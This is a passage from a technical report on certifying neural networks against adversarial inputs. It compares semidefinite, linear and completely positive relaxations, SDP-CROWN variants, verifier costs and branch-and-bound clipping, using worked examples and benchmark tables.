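A semidefinite relaxation connects all the neurons in a network at once, so the verifier doesn't have to choose which ones to group. In the running example, the basic semidefinite program (SDP) gives y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, which proves y ≤ 2.5. The triangle relaxation gives only y ≤ 3. The triangle relaxation is tighter on some other networks, though. The ranking depends on the weights, on which constraints the SDP includes, and on the norm that defines the allowed inputs.

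### The basic SDP as a problem about vectors

*Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the basic SDP. Its variable is the matrix P of products, which must have no negative eigenvalues. The SDP uses the quadratic form of the ReLU and writes each input range l ≤ x ≤ u as the quadratic inequality x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. Both are linear in P.

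The entries of a positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors, so the relaxation in effect replaces every number with a vector. A unit vector e stands for the number 1, and a variable's value is the dot product of its vector with e. In a real run of the network, every vector is a multiple of e. The SDP also allows vectors that point in other directions, which is why it can be loose.

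For vectors, the ReLU equation a² = az becomes a·a = a·z, so a is perpendicular to a − z. This puts a on the sphere with centre z/2 and radius ‖z‖/2, and therefore

e·a ≤ (e·z + ‖z‖)/2.

In the running example, the input ranges become ‖x₁‖ ≤ 1 and ‖x₂‖ ≤ 1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

e·y ≤ e·x₁ + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2.

The first term is at most 1. The squares of the two lengths add up to 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖², which is at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2. The SDP reaches it when x₁ = e and x₂ is a unit vector perpendicular to e. The inputs are then 1 and 0, and each activation is about 1.207. The triangle relaxation allows 1.5 at the same inputs, and the true value is 1.

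The SDP is tighter here because the two neurons share one limit, so if one pre-activation vector has length 2, the other must have length 0. If both could have length 2 at once, the formula would give the triangle's bound, 3.

### A single neuron on which the triangle is tighter

Let x range over [−1, 1], let a = max(x + 0.5, 0), and let the output be a − 0.75x. The output is convex in x and equals 0.75 at both ends of the range, so its maximum is 0.75. The triangle relaxation's upper bound is a ≤ 0.75x + 0.75, and subtracting 0.75x from both sides gives exactly this maximum.

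The basic SDP gives an upper bound of 0.8125 on the output. The pre-activation vector is z = x + 0.5e, so ‖z‖² = ‖x‖² + e·x + 0.25, which is at most 1.25 + e·x. At e·x = −0.25, the SDP allows ‖z‖ = 1 and hence an activation of (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. The output is then 0.625 + 0.1875 = 0.8125, the maximum over all values of e·x. The basic SDP therefore can't prove that the output stays below 0.8, although the triangle can.

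For a neuron with one input and pre-activation limits l and u, the SDP's upper limit on a is z/2 + ½√((l + u)z − lu). This curve meets the chord at both ends of the range and lies above it in between, unless |l| = u, when the two coincide. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the triangle is tighter for a single ReLU. It can also be tighter for several, although they say the SDP is tighter in that case. For two copies of the neuron above with separate inputs, the SDP bounds the sum of the outputs by 1.625 and the triangle by 1.5.

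The SDP is at least as tight as the triangle on one-hidden-layer networks with no constant terms and an input box centred at zero. Under these conditions, l = −u and each pre-activation vector has length at most u. The sphere bound therefore implies a ≤ (z + u)/2, which is the triangle's chord constraint. The running example satisfies these conditions.

The basic SDP is also neither always tighter nor always looser than the linear relaxations in the previous section. The table gives upper bounds for networks from earlier in this report, so a smaller number means a tighter bound. "Input-vector" means relaxing each neuron over all its inputs, and "joint" means relaxing the unstable neurons of a layer together.

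| Output | Triangle | Input-vector | Joint | Basic SDP | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y in the running example | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.414 | 2 |
| y − x₁ in the running example | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.414 | 1 |
| x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), inputs in [0, 1] | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.207 | 1 |
| max(x + 0.5, 0) − 0.75x | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |

The SDP is looser than all three linear methods in the last row, but tighter than each of them in at least one other row.

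### Linear cuts that restore the order

Adding the triangle's upper line, the chord, for every unstable neuron makes the SDP at least as tight as the triangle. The SDP already contains the two lower lines, so the values that any allowed matrix assigns to the inputs and neurons then satisfy every constraint of the triangle program, and the inclusion rule applies. In the one-neuron example, the chord lowers the SDP's bound from 0.8125 to 0.75. In the running example, the bound stays at 2.414. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, credit Batten and colleagues with tightening the SDP through linear cuts in 2021. Adding the constraints of any other linear relaxation likewise makes the SDP at least as tight as that relaxation. For instance, adding the joint constraint for the running example lowers the SDP's bound on y to 2.

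The guarantee requires both programs to use the same limits l and u in the hidden layers. The SDP is valid without such limits, but it needs them to be useful on deep networks. Raghunathan and colleagues add the same quadratic range constraint for every hidden activation as for the inputs, with limits from interval arithmetic. Without these constraints, the SDP left more than 90 percent of images uncertified. A triangle program with better intermediate bounds can beat an SDP that relies on interval arithmetic, even when the SDP includes the chords.

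### How large the advantage can be

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two relaxations can grow with the size of the network. They consider a network with d inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of m neurons. Each weight is randomly +1 or −1, and the output is the sum of the activations.

When every input is 0, the triangle relaxation allows each neuron an output of d/2, half its upper limit, so its bound is at least md/2. The SDP constrains the neurons jointly. No activation vector is longer than its pre-activation vector, and the squared lengths of the pre-activation vectors sum to at most d‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The SDP's bound is therefore at most √(md)‖W‖. When the weights are random signs, ‖W‖ is very likely to be at most a constant times √m + √d. If m and d are equal, the triangle's bound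 is then larger by a factor proportional to √d.

The SDP also did well on trained networks, whose weights are not random. Raghunathan and colleagues tested 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. On a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained to minimize a bound from the linear program, the linear program failed to certify 22 percent of the images and the SDP 20 percent. PGD attacks succeeded on 18 percent. On a network of the same size trained with a different bound, the linear program failed to certify 97 percent and the SDP 20 percent. Poor intermediate bounds did not cause this difference, because interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation limits for a single hidden layer. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a 4-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

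In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studies when the basic SDP is exact for a modified problem, which is to find the smallest Euclidean perturbation that moves the last hidden layer's activations to within a distance ρ of a chosen target. For a single ReLU with target 1 and starting input −1, the SDP is loose exactly when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. For one hidden layer, it is exact if ρ is small compared with the target activations and the starting point is close enough to the target. With several hidden layers, it is usually loose. The ordinary attack problem, in which any misclassification counts, is the limit as ρ goes to infinity, so exactness at a finite ρ doesn't imply exactness for the ordinary problem.

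### From the basic SDP to an exact convex program

Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, give a convex program with no gap. They split each pre-activation into two non-negative parts, z = p − n, with p = a and n = a − z, so the ReLU condition becomes pn = 0. As before, the variables are the entries of a matrix of products, but this matrix must be completely positive, meaning it is a sum of matrices vvᵀ where no vector v has a negative entry.

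Each v represents a possible state of the network, up to a scale factor. The program requires the products pn to add up to 0 across all states. No product can be negative, so each must be 0, and every state satisfies the ReLU condition on its own. In the basic SDP, the vectors may have negative entries, so a positive product in one state can cancel a negative product in another.

The network's linear equations hold in every state even without complete positivity. For each equation w·λ = b, where λ lists the network's variables, the program imposes both the equation and its square, (w·λ)² = b². The average of (w·λ − b)² over the states is then b² − 2b² + b² = 0, so every state satisfies the equation. Brown and colleagues conclude that only the inequality constraints can produce a gap when a verifier relaxes complete positivity.

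The exact program is convex but still intractable, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative program replaces complete positivity with two weaker conditions, that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue and no negative entry. This is an SDP again. For lower bounds on the margin, the order is

basic SDP ≤ doubly non-negative program ≤ completely positive program = true margin.

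The inclusion rule proves this order if the programs share all their other constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues add range constraints in the hidden layers. The exact program does not include these constraints, so the first inequality is guaranteed on deeper networks only if the verifier also adds them to the doubly non-negative program.

Requiring non-negative entries adds a constraint for every pair of quantities that cannot be negative. These include the distances from each input to the ends of its range. In the one-neuron example, x ≤ 1 means that 1.5 − z is non-negative, and x ≥ −1 means that z + 0.5 is. Multiplying the first by a and the second by n, and using a·n = 0, gives

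‖a‖² ≤ 1.5(e·a) and ‖n‖² ≤ 0.5(e·n).

Since a and n are perpendicular, (e·a)²/‖a‖² + (e·n)²/‖n‖² is at most 1. Substituting the two inequalities gives (e·a)/1.5 + (e·n)/0.5 ≤ 1, and replacing n with a − z gives the triangle's chord. The doubly non-negative program therefore gives the exact bound, 0.75, without added cuts.

It also excludes the point where the basic SDP reached 2.414 in the running example. If e·x₁ = 1, then x₁ = e, and the non-negative quantity 1 + x₂ equals z₁. Its product with n₁ is z₁·n₁ = −‖n₁‖², which is non-negative only if n₁ = 0. The first neuron's activation then equals z₁. The same argument applies to the second neuron, so y = z₁ + z₂ = 2.

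Several methods can tighten the relaxation. The doubly non-negative program is the first level of a hierarchy of SDPs that approach the completely positive program, and each level takes more computation than the last. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) instead adds linear constraints that exclude the relaxation's current solution when that solution is loose. The gap shrinks to zero as iterations increase.

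Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that their relaxation is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. The relaxation proves a bound by writing the difference between the bound and the output with sums of squares, using polynomials of degree up to four. The theorem requires each unstable neuron to share inputs with at most one other. When two neurons share inputs, their weights on those inputs must be proportional, and each must have enough private inputs to switch its phase whatever values the shared inputs take. The objective must also meet a further condition. Few trained networks would satisfy these conditions. The theorem does not cover the running example, because its neurons share both inputs with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1).

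### Solving the doubly non-negative program

In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tried to make the doubly non-negative program faster to solve. They write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. This greatly reduces the number of variables, but the problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. The value there is not a safe lower bound, because it can be higher than the relaxation's true minimum and even the network's.

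They therefore added a separate check of whether a solution is globally optimal. The check builds a matrix from the solution's Lagrange multipliers. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalue, the solution is globally optimal. The doubly non-negative program usually allows many sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may produce a negative eigenvalue even though another set would not, so the check searches for the set that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue.

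The main test used 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report that their bound matched the exact MILP answer on 95 percent of them, while the basic SDP left large gaps. They also tested 100 random networks at each of several greater widths and depths. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances, and the two-column solver found the relaxation's optimum in 84 to 100 percent of cases, depending on architecture. Most of the misses therefore came from the solver, not the relaxation.

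A successful check guarantees that the solver found the relaxation's minimum, so its value is a valid bound, up to numerical tolerances. The bound may still be below the true margin, because the relaxation itself may have a gap. A failed check can mean that the solution is only a local optimum or that the search for multipliers ran out of time. In a small share of cases, the bound matched the MILP answer but the check still failed, so a user without that answer could not rely on the bound.

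The check also removes most of the speed advantage for now, because it solves an SDP as large as the original one. Zhang and colleagues point out that the search can stop at the first set of multipliers that works, but they leave a faster version to future work. Their timing comparison used a single fixed input, so it does not show how long real verification problems would take. Whether the relaxation is often exact on large trained networks remains an open question.

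### Why the input norm changes the ranking

The SDP gains more than linear relaxations do when the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball instead of the box assumed so far. The squared length of the perturbation is a sum of entries of P, so the SDP can represent the ball with a single linear constraint.

If the inputs of the running example must satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the pre-activations range over [−√2, √2] and the true maximum of y is still 2.

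| Input set | Triangle | Basic SDP | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box, both inputs in [−1, 1] | 3 | 2.414 | 2 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 2.414 | 2 | 2 |

On the disc, the squared lengths of the two pre-activation vectors add up to at most 2, so their lengths also add up to at most 2. The SDP's bound is then 1 + 1 = 2, which is exact. The triangle relaxation uses only the range of each neuron, so its bound is 1 + √2.

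The difference grows with the number of neurons because bound propagation uses lines that must hold over a box, including its corners. Suppose the pre-activations of n ReLUs form a ball of radius ρ around zero. The corners of the box around this ball are √n times as far from zero as the ball's surface. The chord for each ReLU is a ≤ (z + ρ)/2, where z is the pre-activation and a is the activation, so the sum of the activations is at most half the sum of the pre-activations plus an offset of nρ/2. On the ball itself, an offset of (√n)ρ/2 is enough.

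### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN uses this smaller offset in back-substitution. At each layer it takes the slopes from α-CROWN, which are valid on the box, and recomputes the offset so that the linear bound has to hold only on the ball. Chiu and colleagues derive the new offset from an SDP, but it can also be seen as a penalty calculation.

Let the ball have centre ẑ and radius ρ, and let c and g hold the weights on the activations and the slopes of the linear bound. The verifier needs a number h such that c·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ h throughout the ball. It adds (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) to the left side, with λ > 0, and minimizes over all z. The added term is never positive inside the ball, so the minimum is a valid h for any λ. The problem also splits into a separate minimization for each neuron, each with a closed-form solution:

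h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ) Σ φᵢ²], where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer, λ, which the verifier optimizes by gradient steps along with the slopes. For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives the tightest offset valid for the chosen slopes. In the example with n neurons, this offset is √n times smaller than α-CROWN's. Maximizing the linear part over the ball adds √nρ/2 to both bounds. The final bound is √nρ for SDP-CROWN, which is exact, and (n + √n)ρ/2 for α-CROWN, which is larger by a factor of (√n + 1)/2.

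For balls with other centres, the formula can be looser than α-CROWN. In one dimension a ball is an interval, so the earlier one-neuron example applies. With z in [−0.5, 1.5] and a slope of 0.75, the chord has an offset of 0.375, while the formula gives 0.4375. Both offsets are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses the interval limits together with the ball.

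In the 2025 experiments, Chiu and colleagues used the first 200 test images for each network. They retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of input change. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5 percent of the images and took 73 seconds per image on average, while α-CROWN certified 2.5 percent and took 47 seconds. An attack showed that at most 72.5 percent could be robust. LipNaive, a simple baseline that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, certified 47.5 percent in about a second, so most of the gap between α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN on this network can be closed without an SDP.

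The SDP-CROWN paper describes its method as approaching the tightness of full SDP methods, but only one network in the comparison was small enough to test this. On that MNIST network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5 percent of the images and BM-Full, a full SDP solver, certified 53 percent. Three verifiers that use branch and bound (β-CROWN, BICCOS and GCP-CROWN) certified 36 to 41 percent.

The 53 percent figure for BM-Full should be treated with caution. The 2026 follow-up reports using the same networks and settings, but its attack shows that at most 50.5 percent of the images are robust. A sound verifier cannot certify 53 percent of the same images, so either one of the figures is wrong or the two experiments differed in some way.

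### Keeping the shape of the pre-activation set

SDP-CROWN needs a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid at every layer, but a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. The method encloses the tilted ellipsoid in an axis-aligned one, which can be much larger.

For example, let the inputs form the unit disc, and let z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ + 0.1x₂. The two pre-activations never differ by more than 0.1. The input (1, 0) gives the point (1, 1), and any axis-aligned ellipse centred at zero that contains (1, 1) also contains (−1, 1), where the pre-activations differ by 2. The smallest box around the true set also contains (−1, 1), so intersecting the box with the ellipse does not exclude that point.

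SDP-CROWN does best on networks with Lipschitz regularization because, on those networks, even a ball propagated with the layers' Lipschitz constants stays close to the true set. Without the regularization, a layer can stretch some directions much more than others, and the enclosing ellipsoid is too wide in the directions that the layer stretches least. In the worst direction, it is too wide by a factor equal to the ratio between the layer's largest and smallest stretch factors, after scaling by the semiaxes of the ellipsoids.

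In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu and colleagues keep the equation z = Wx + b as an additional constraint, where x lies in the set carried over from the previous layer. For a Euclidean input ball, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. Looseness in earlier layers still affects later ones, but applying the weight matrix adds no more.

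The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, also reduces functional loss, which comes from using a linear bound that is not the best one for the chosen set. It does this by optimizing the slopes freely. The 2025 version takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which computes them for the box, so it can shift the bound up or down but cannot adjust the slopes to the smaller set. This causes no loss for balls centred at zero, but it can for others.

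Using the exact shape would require a large, dense SDP at every step. The method replaces the SDP condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. To bound the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, it adds each row's diagonal entry to a weighted sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries, then takes the largest total. The bound is sound for any positive weights, so the verifier can optimize them too. In a convolutional layer, most entries are zero, which keeps the calculation fast on a graphics card.

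The table shows the certified accuracy and average time per image for nine of the 14 networks in the 2026 experiments. Only the first four have Lipschitz regularization. BaB stands for branch and bound. The methods that use it, including BICCOS, have a limit of 150 seconds per instance. NOR means normal training, and Adv or ADV means adversarial training.

| Network and Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image + BaB | Limit from attack |
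| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.4 s) | 40.5% (58 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 49.5% (8.4 s) | 50.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 0% (8.2 s) | 0% (150 s) | 79.5% (33 s) | 82.5% (5.1 s) | 82.5% (7.4 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 0% (3.2 s) | 3% (143 s) | 49.5% (9.0 s) | 52.5% (6.7 s) | 58% (11 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 70.5% (14 s) | 72.5% |
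| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3% (2.3 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0% (2.5 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5% (2.3 s) | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
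| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The affine-image method without branch and bound improves on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 11.5 percentage points on all nine networks with Lipschitz regularization, and by 17 to 57.5 points on the five without it. The geometric explanation predicts the larger gain, since SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids are much too large on the unregularized networks. LipNaive certifies 29 to 77.5 percent on the regularized networks and nothing on the others.

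The affine-image method's tighter bounds take roughly three times as long to compute as SDP-CROWN's on the three unregularized CIFAR-10 networks. The method is still faster than BICCOS on these networks, and the share of images it certifies is 24 to 26.5 points higher. With branch and bound, it comes within 2 points of the upper limit set by the attack on every regularized network, but gaps of 11 to 14.5 points remain on the three unregularized CIFAR-10 networks.

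Chiu and colleagues also measured the effect of each change by comparing margins averaged over 20 images and nine wrong classes. On unregularized networks, optimizing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's bounds, adding the affine image tightened them further, and optimizing the weights in the eigenvalue bound gave the best result. On regularized networks, all versions gave almost the same bounds. The differences between methods were small at small radii and grew with the radius.

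All these results are for Euclidean perturbations, so they do not show that SDP-CROWN or its successor would beat α-CROWN on an ℓ∞ box. The 2025 method can propagate its ellipsoids only from Euclidean input sets. The affine-image constraint also works for other norms, including ℓ∞, but the main experiments did not test those norms.

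## What each method costs to run

The running times reported so far depend on the hardware, the software and the networks tested, so the methods are easier to compare by counting operations on one network. This comparison uses a fully connected network with 1,000 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten classes, and assumes that every hidden neuron is unstable.

| Method | Growth for m hidden layers of n neurons | Work in the example |
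| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval | mn² | 10 million multiplications |
| Zonotope | m²n³ | 10 billion multiplications |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | m²n³ | 20 billion multiplications |
| α-CROWN, optimizing every bound | m²n³ per gradient step | 40 billion multiplications per step |
| Triangle program for every neuron | about 2mn linear programs | 8,000 linear programs |
| Groups of three neurons, as in PRIMA | number of groups, plus the linear programs | up to 160,000 extra bounds per layer |
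| Basic SDP | one matrix of side about mn | a matrix of side 6,001 |
| MILP | exponential in the number of unstable neurons | up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ phase patterns |

### Where the counts come from

Interval arithmetic uses each of the five million hidden-layer weights twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones. It stores only two numbers per neuron.

Back-substitution takes 2,000 times as many multiplications because it works back to the input from every hidden neuron, as it does from the outputs. To bound the second layer, the verifier multiplies that layer's 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix by the first layer's. The third layer needs two such products, the fourth three and the fifth four, for a total of ten. Each product takes a billion multiplications, and the verifier computes all ten twice, once for the lower limits and once for the upper. Bounding the nine margins at the end adds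 only 45 million multiplications, because it starts from nine rows instead of 1,000.

*Certified but Private* (2026) derives the m²n³ growth from the same two nested loops over the layers. Doubling the depth therefore makes CROWN about four times slower, and doubling the width makes it eight times slower. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a much lower figure for relaxation-based verifiers, a fixed number of passes over the network's weights. That figure is correct for interval arithmetic or for a single back-substitution from the output, but full CROWN makes a pass for every hidden neuron.

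A zonotope verifier works forwards, writing each pre-activation as a linear function of the inputs plus one error term for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. It takes half as many multiplications as CROWN because the upper and lower lines are parallel and share their coefficients. But each unstable neuron adds a term, so by the fifth layer the verifier stores five million coefficients, while back-substitution needs one million each for the upper and lower bounds.

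Each gradient step of α-CROWN repeats the back-substitution and then uses about the same number of multiplications to compute the gradient. If the verifier optimizes only the nine margins, a step takes about 90 million multiplications instead of 40 billion. Giving every hidden bound its own slopes would also require storing 20 million slopes. Sharing slopes within a layer, as β-CROWN does, reduces this to about 20,000.

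For the triangle relaxation, interval arithmetic gives exact limits in the first layer, and each of the other 4,000 neurons needs one linear program per limit. The programs for one layer are independent, so they can run on separate processor cores, but only after the previous layer is finished. A program for a neuron in the fifth layer contains four million weights. The number and size of these programs explain why the experiment by Salman and colleagues took 22 CPU-years on small networks.

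Joint constraints add work for every group of neurons. For example, if PRIMA divides a layer into 20 sets of 50 neurons and forms groups of three that share at most one neuron, each set allows up to 400 groups. Each group needs bounds on 20 sums of two or three pre-activations, so the layer needs up to 160,000 extra back-substitutions, compared with 2,000 for the bounds on individual neurons.

The matrix in the basic SDP has 1,000 rows for the inputs, 5,000 for the activations and one for the number 1. Multiplying two matrices of that size takes about 216 billion multiplications, roughly ten times as many as all of CROWN, and a solver performs many such operations. According to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), standard interior-point solvers take time proportional to n⁶ and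 memory proportional to n⁴, where n is now the total number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues describe the time as roughly cubic. The exponent depends on the solver and on the number of constraints, which is much larger if the program constrains every pair of neurons.

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing the matrix by solving a dual problem. Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the dual multipliers and the weights. They estimate it with an iterative method that multiplies this matrix by vectors, which amounts to passing the vectors forwards and backwards through the network. In the example, one matrix-vector multiplication takes about 10 million scalar multiplications, as many as interval arithmetic.

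Memory then grows only linearly with the number of neurons, and the running time depends mainly on how many steps the solver needs. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Dathathri and colleagues certified 88 percent of images, compared with 1 percent for linear relaxations. An iterative estimate of the smallest eigenvalue can be too high, though never too low, so a sound final bound needs a safety margin or a more careful eigenvalue computation.

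### What a GPU can run in parallel

Back-substitution suits GPUs because it consists of matrix products, and each row of the matrix belongs to a different neuron. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) uses this in GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. On an MNIST network with six layers of 500 neurons, the median time per image fell from 8.3 seconds on a 14-core processor to 9 milliseconds. GPUPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding, which doubles the memory it needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

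GPUPoly is faster than the CPU version both because it runs on a GPU and because it skips stable neurons. It was about 900 to 1,900 times faster on three normally trained networks, but 22,000 to 68,000 times faster on three trained for provable robustness. Such training usually leaves fewer unstable neurons, which probably explains much of the difference.

On large networks, memory is often the tighter limit. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that CROWN's memory use grows with the largest product of two layer widths. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the example of a hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 GB. If the next layer were equally wide, the back-substitution matrix between the two would take about 275 GB. To save memory,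 a verifier can process the matrix's rows in smaller batches, as GPUPoly does, but this reduces parallelism.

### Convolutions and stable neurons

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so most entries in the back-substitution matrix are zero. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the patch is 5 × 5 two layers back and 11 × 11 five layers back. An 11 × 11 patch covers 12 percent of the positions in a 32 × 32 layer. If the filters move two pixels at a time, the patch is 31 × 31 four layers back, and skipping the zeros saves almost nothing. GPUPoly packs each patch into a small dense matrix so it can skip the zeros and still use fast matrix products.

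Skipping stable neurons reduces the computation for every family of methods. If quickly computed bounds show that 90 percent of the neurons in each layer of the example are stable, CROWN needs limits for only the remaining 10 percent, which takes about 2 billion multiplications, and the triangle method needs 800 linear programs. A stable neuron is a linear function of the previous layer, so the SDP can eliminate it. The SDP's matrix shrinks to 1,501 by 1,501, and multiplying two matrices of that size takes one sixty-fourth as many multiplications as before.

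Interval bounds become loose in deep layers and miss many stable neurons. GPUPoly therefore rechecks stability during back-substitution and drops a neuron's row as soon as the current bounds prove that neuron stable. It also updates the interval bounds of later layers whenever it tightens an earlier layer's bounds. These shortcuts don't change the final bounds, because a stable neuron's relaxation is exact no matter how wide its bounds are.

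### Hybrids that spend effort unevenly

Hidden neurons account for more than 99 percent of CROWN's computation in the example. CROWN-IBP avoids this by using interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and back-substitution only for the margins, which reduces the number of multiplications from 20 billion to about 55 million. Müller and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with GPUPoly on the same GPU. The table shows how many images each method proved robust and its median time per image.

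| Network | Correctly classified images | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST 6×500, normal training | 9,844 | 0 (0.13 ms) | 7,291 (9.06 ms) |
| MNIST ConvSuper, normal training | 9,901 | 0 (0.30 ms) | 8,885 (266 ms) |
| MNIST ConvBig, trained for provable robustness | 9,703 | 5,312 (0.22 ms) | 8,809 (0.54 ms) |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.4, trained with CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 (0.19 ms) | 9,338 (2.92 ms) |

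The hybrid was fast on the normally trained networks but verified no images. On the network trained with the hybrid's own bounds, it verified all but six of the images that GPUPoly did, in about a fifteenth of the time.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* describes an intermediate option. The verifier back-substitutes through at most v layers, then inserts the bounds it has already computed for the layer it has reached, which are linear in the input. The number of steps grows as vm instead of m². With v = 1, the example needs four large matrix products for each side instead of ten. Because the inserted bounds are already fixed, the verifier can miss cancellations between neurons that a full back-substitution would find.

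Another kind of hybrid spends more time on selected neurons. Partial multi-neuron relaxation applies joint constraints to them. During branch and bound, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each unstable neuron affects the output and tightens the bounds of only the highest-scoring ones.

### One tight bound or many cheap ones

A verifier with a fixed time budget can compute one tight bound, or split the problem and use a faster bounding method on each part. As Shmuel and Katz explain, branch-and-bound verifiers tighten bounds after each split to limit the growth of the search tree. If a tighter bound takes r times as long per subproblem, it saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by more than a factor of r. In a tree that doubles at every level, this means removing more than log₂ r levels.

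Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing the intermediate bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while re-evaluating the stored linear bounds over a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. Recomputation would have to make the tree of subproblems about five levels shallower to be worthwhile. Most implementations therefore compute the intermediate bounds once, before splitting, and keep them.

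Clip-and-Verify tightens these bounds without recomputing them, by using linear constraints the verifier already has. In the running example, the chords give y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. The verifier can therefore discard that part of the box, leaving 0.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1. Both pre-activations now lie in [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the new chords give y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. Together, these two bounds prove the property with little computation and without splitting a neuron, whereas solving one triangle program does not prove it.

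Shrinking the input box in this way is called relaxed clipping. Complete clipping also uses the constraints directly to tighten the limits on individual neurons, which takes longer. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on benchmarks from VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition. The networks control physical systems (lsnc), help aircraft avoid collisions (acasxu) or perform tasks inside computer systems (nn4sys). On each benchmark, the two versions verified the same number of properties.

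| Benchmark | Relaxed clipping: time | Relaxed clipping: subproblems | Complete clipping: time | Complete clipping: subproblems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lsnc | 98 s | 66.4 million | 84 s | 5.3 million |
| acasxu | 150 s | 2.6 million | 169 s | 1.5 million |
| nn4sys | 1,166 s | 2.3 million | 2,846 s | 2.1 million |

Complete clipping always needed fewer subproblems but was faster only on lsnc, where it took about 11 times as long per subproblem and reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 12. On nn4sys, it took 2.6 times as long per subproblem and reduced the number by only 7 percent.

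On harder problems, the tighter bound can take less time overall. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove the stability of a neural network that controls a simulated quadrotor, with a three-day time limit. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours, and with complete clipping in 22. On a version with a larger region to verify, it finished only with complete clipping.

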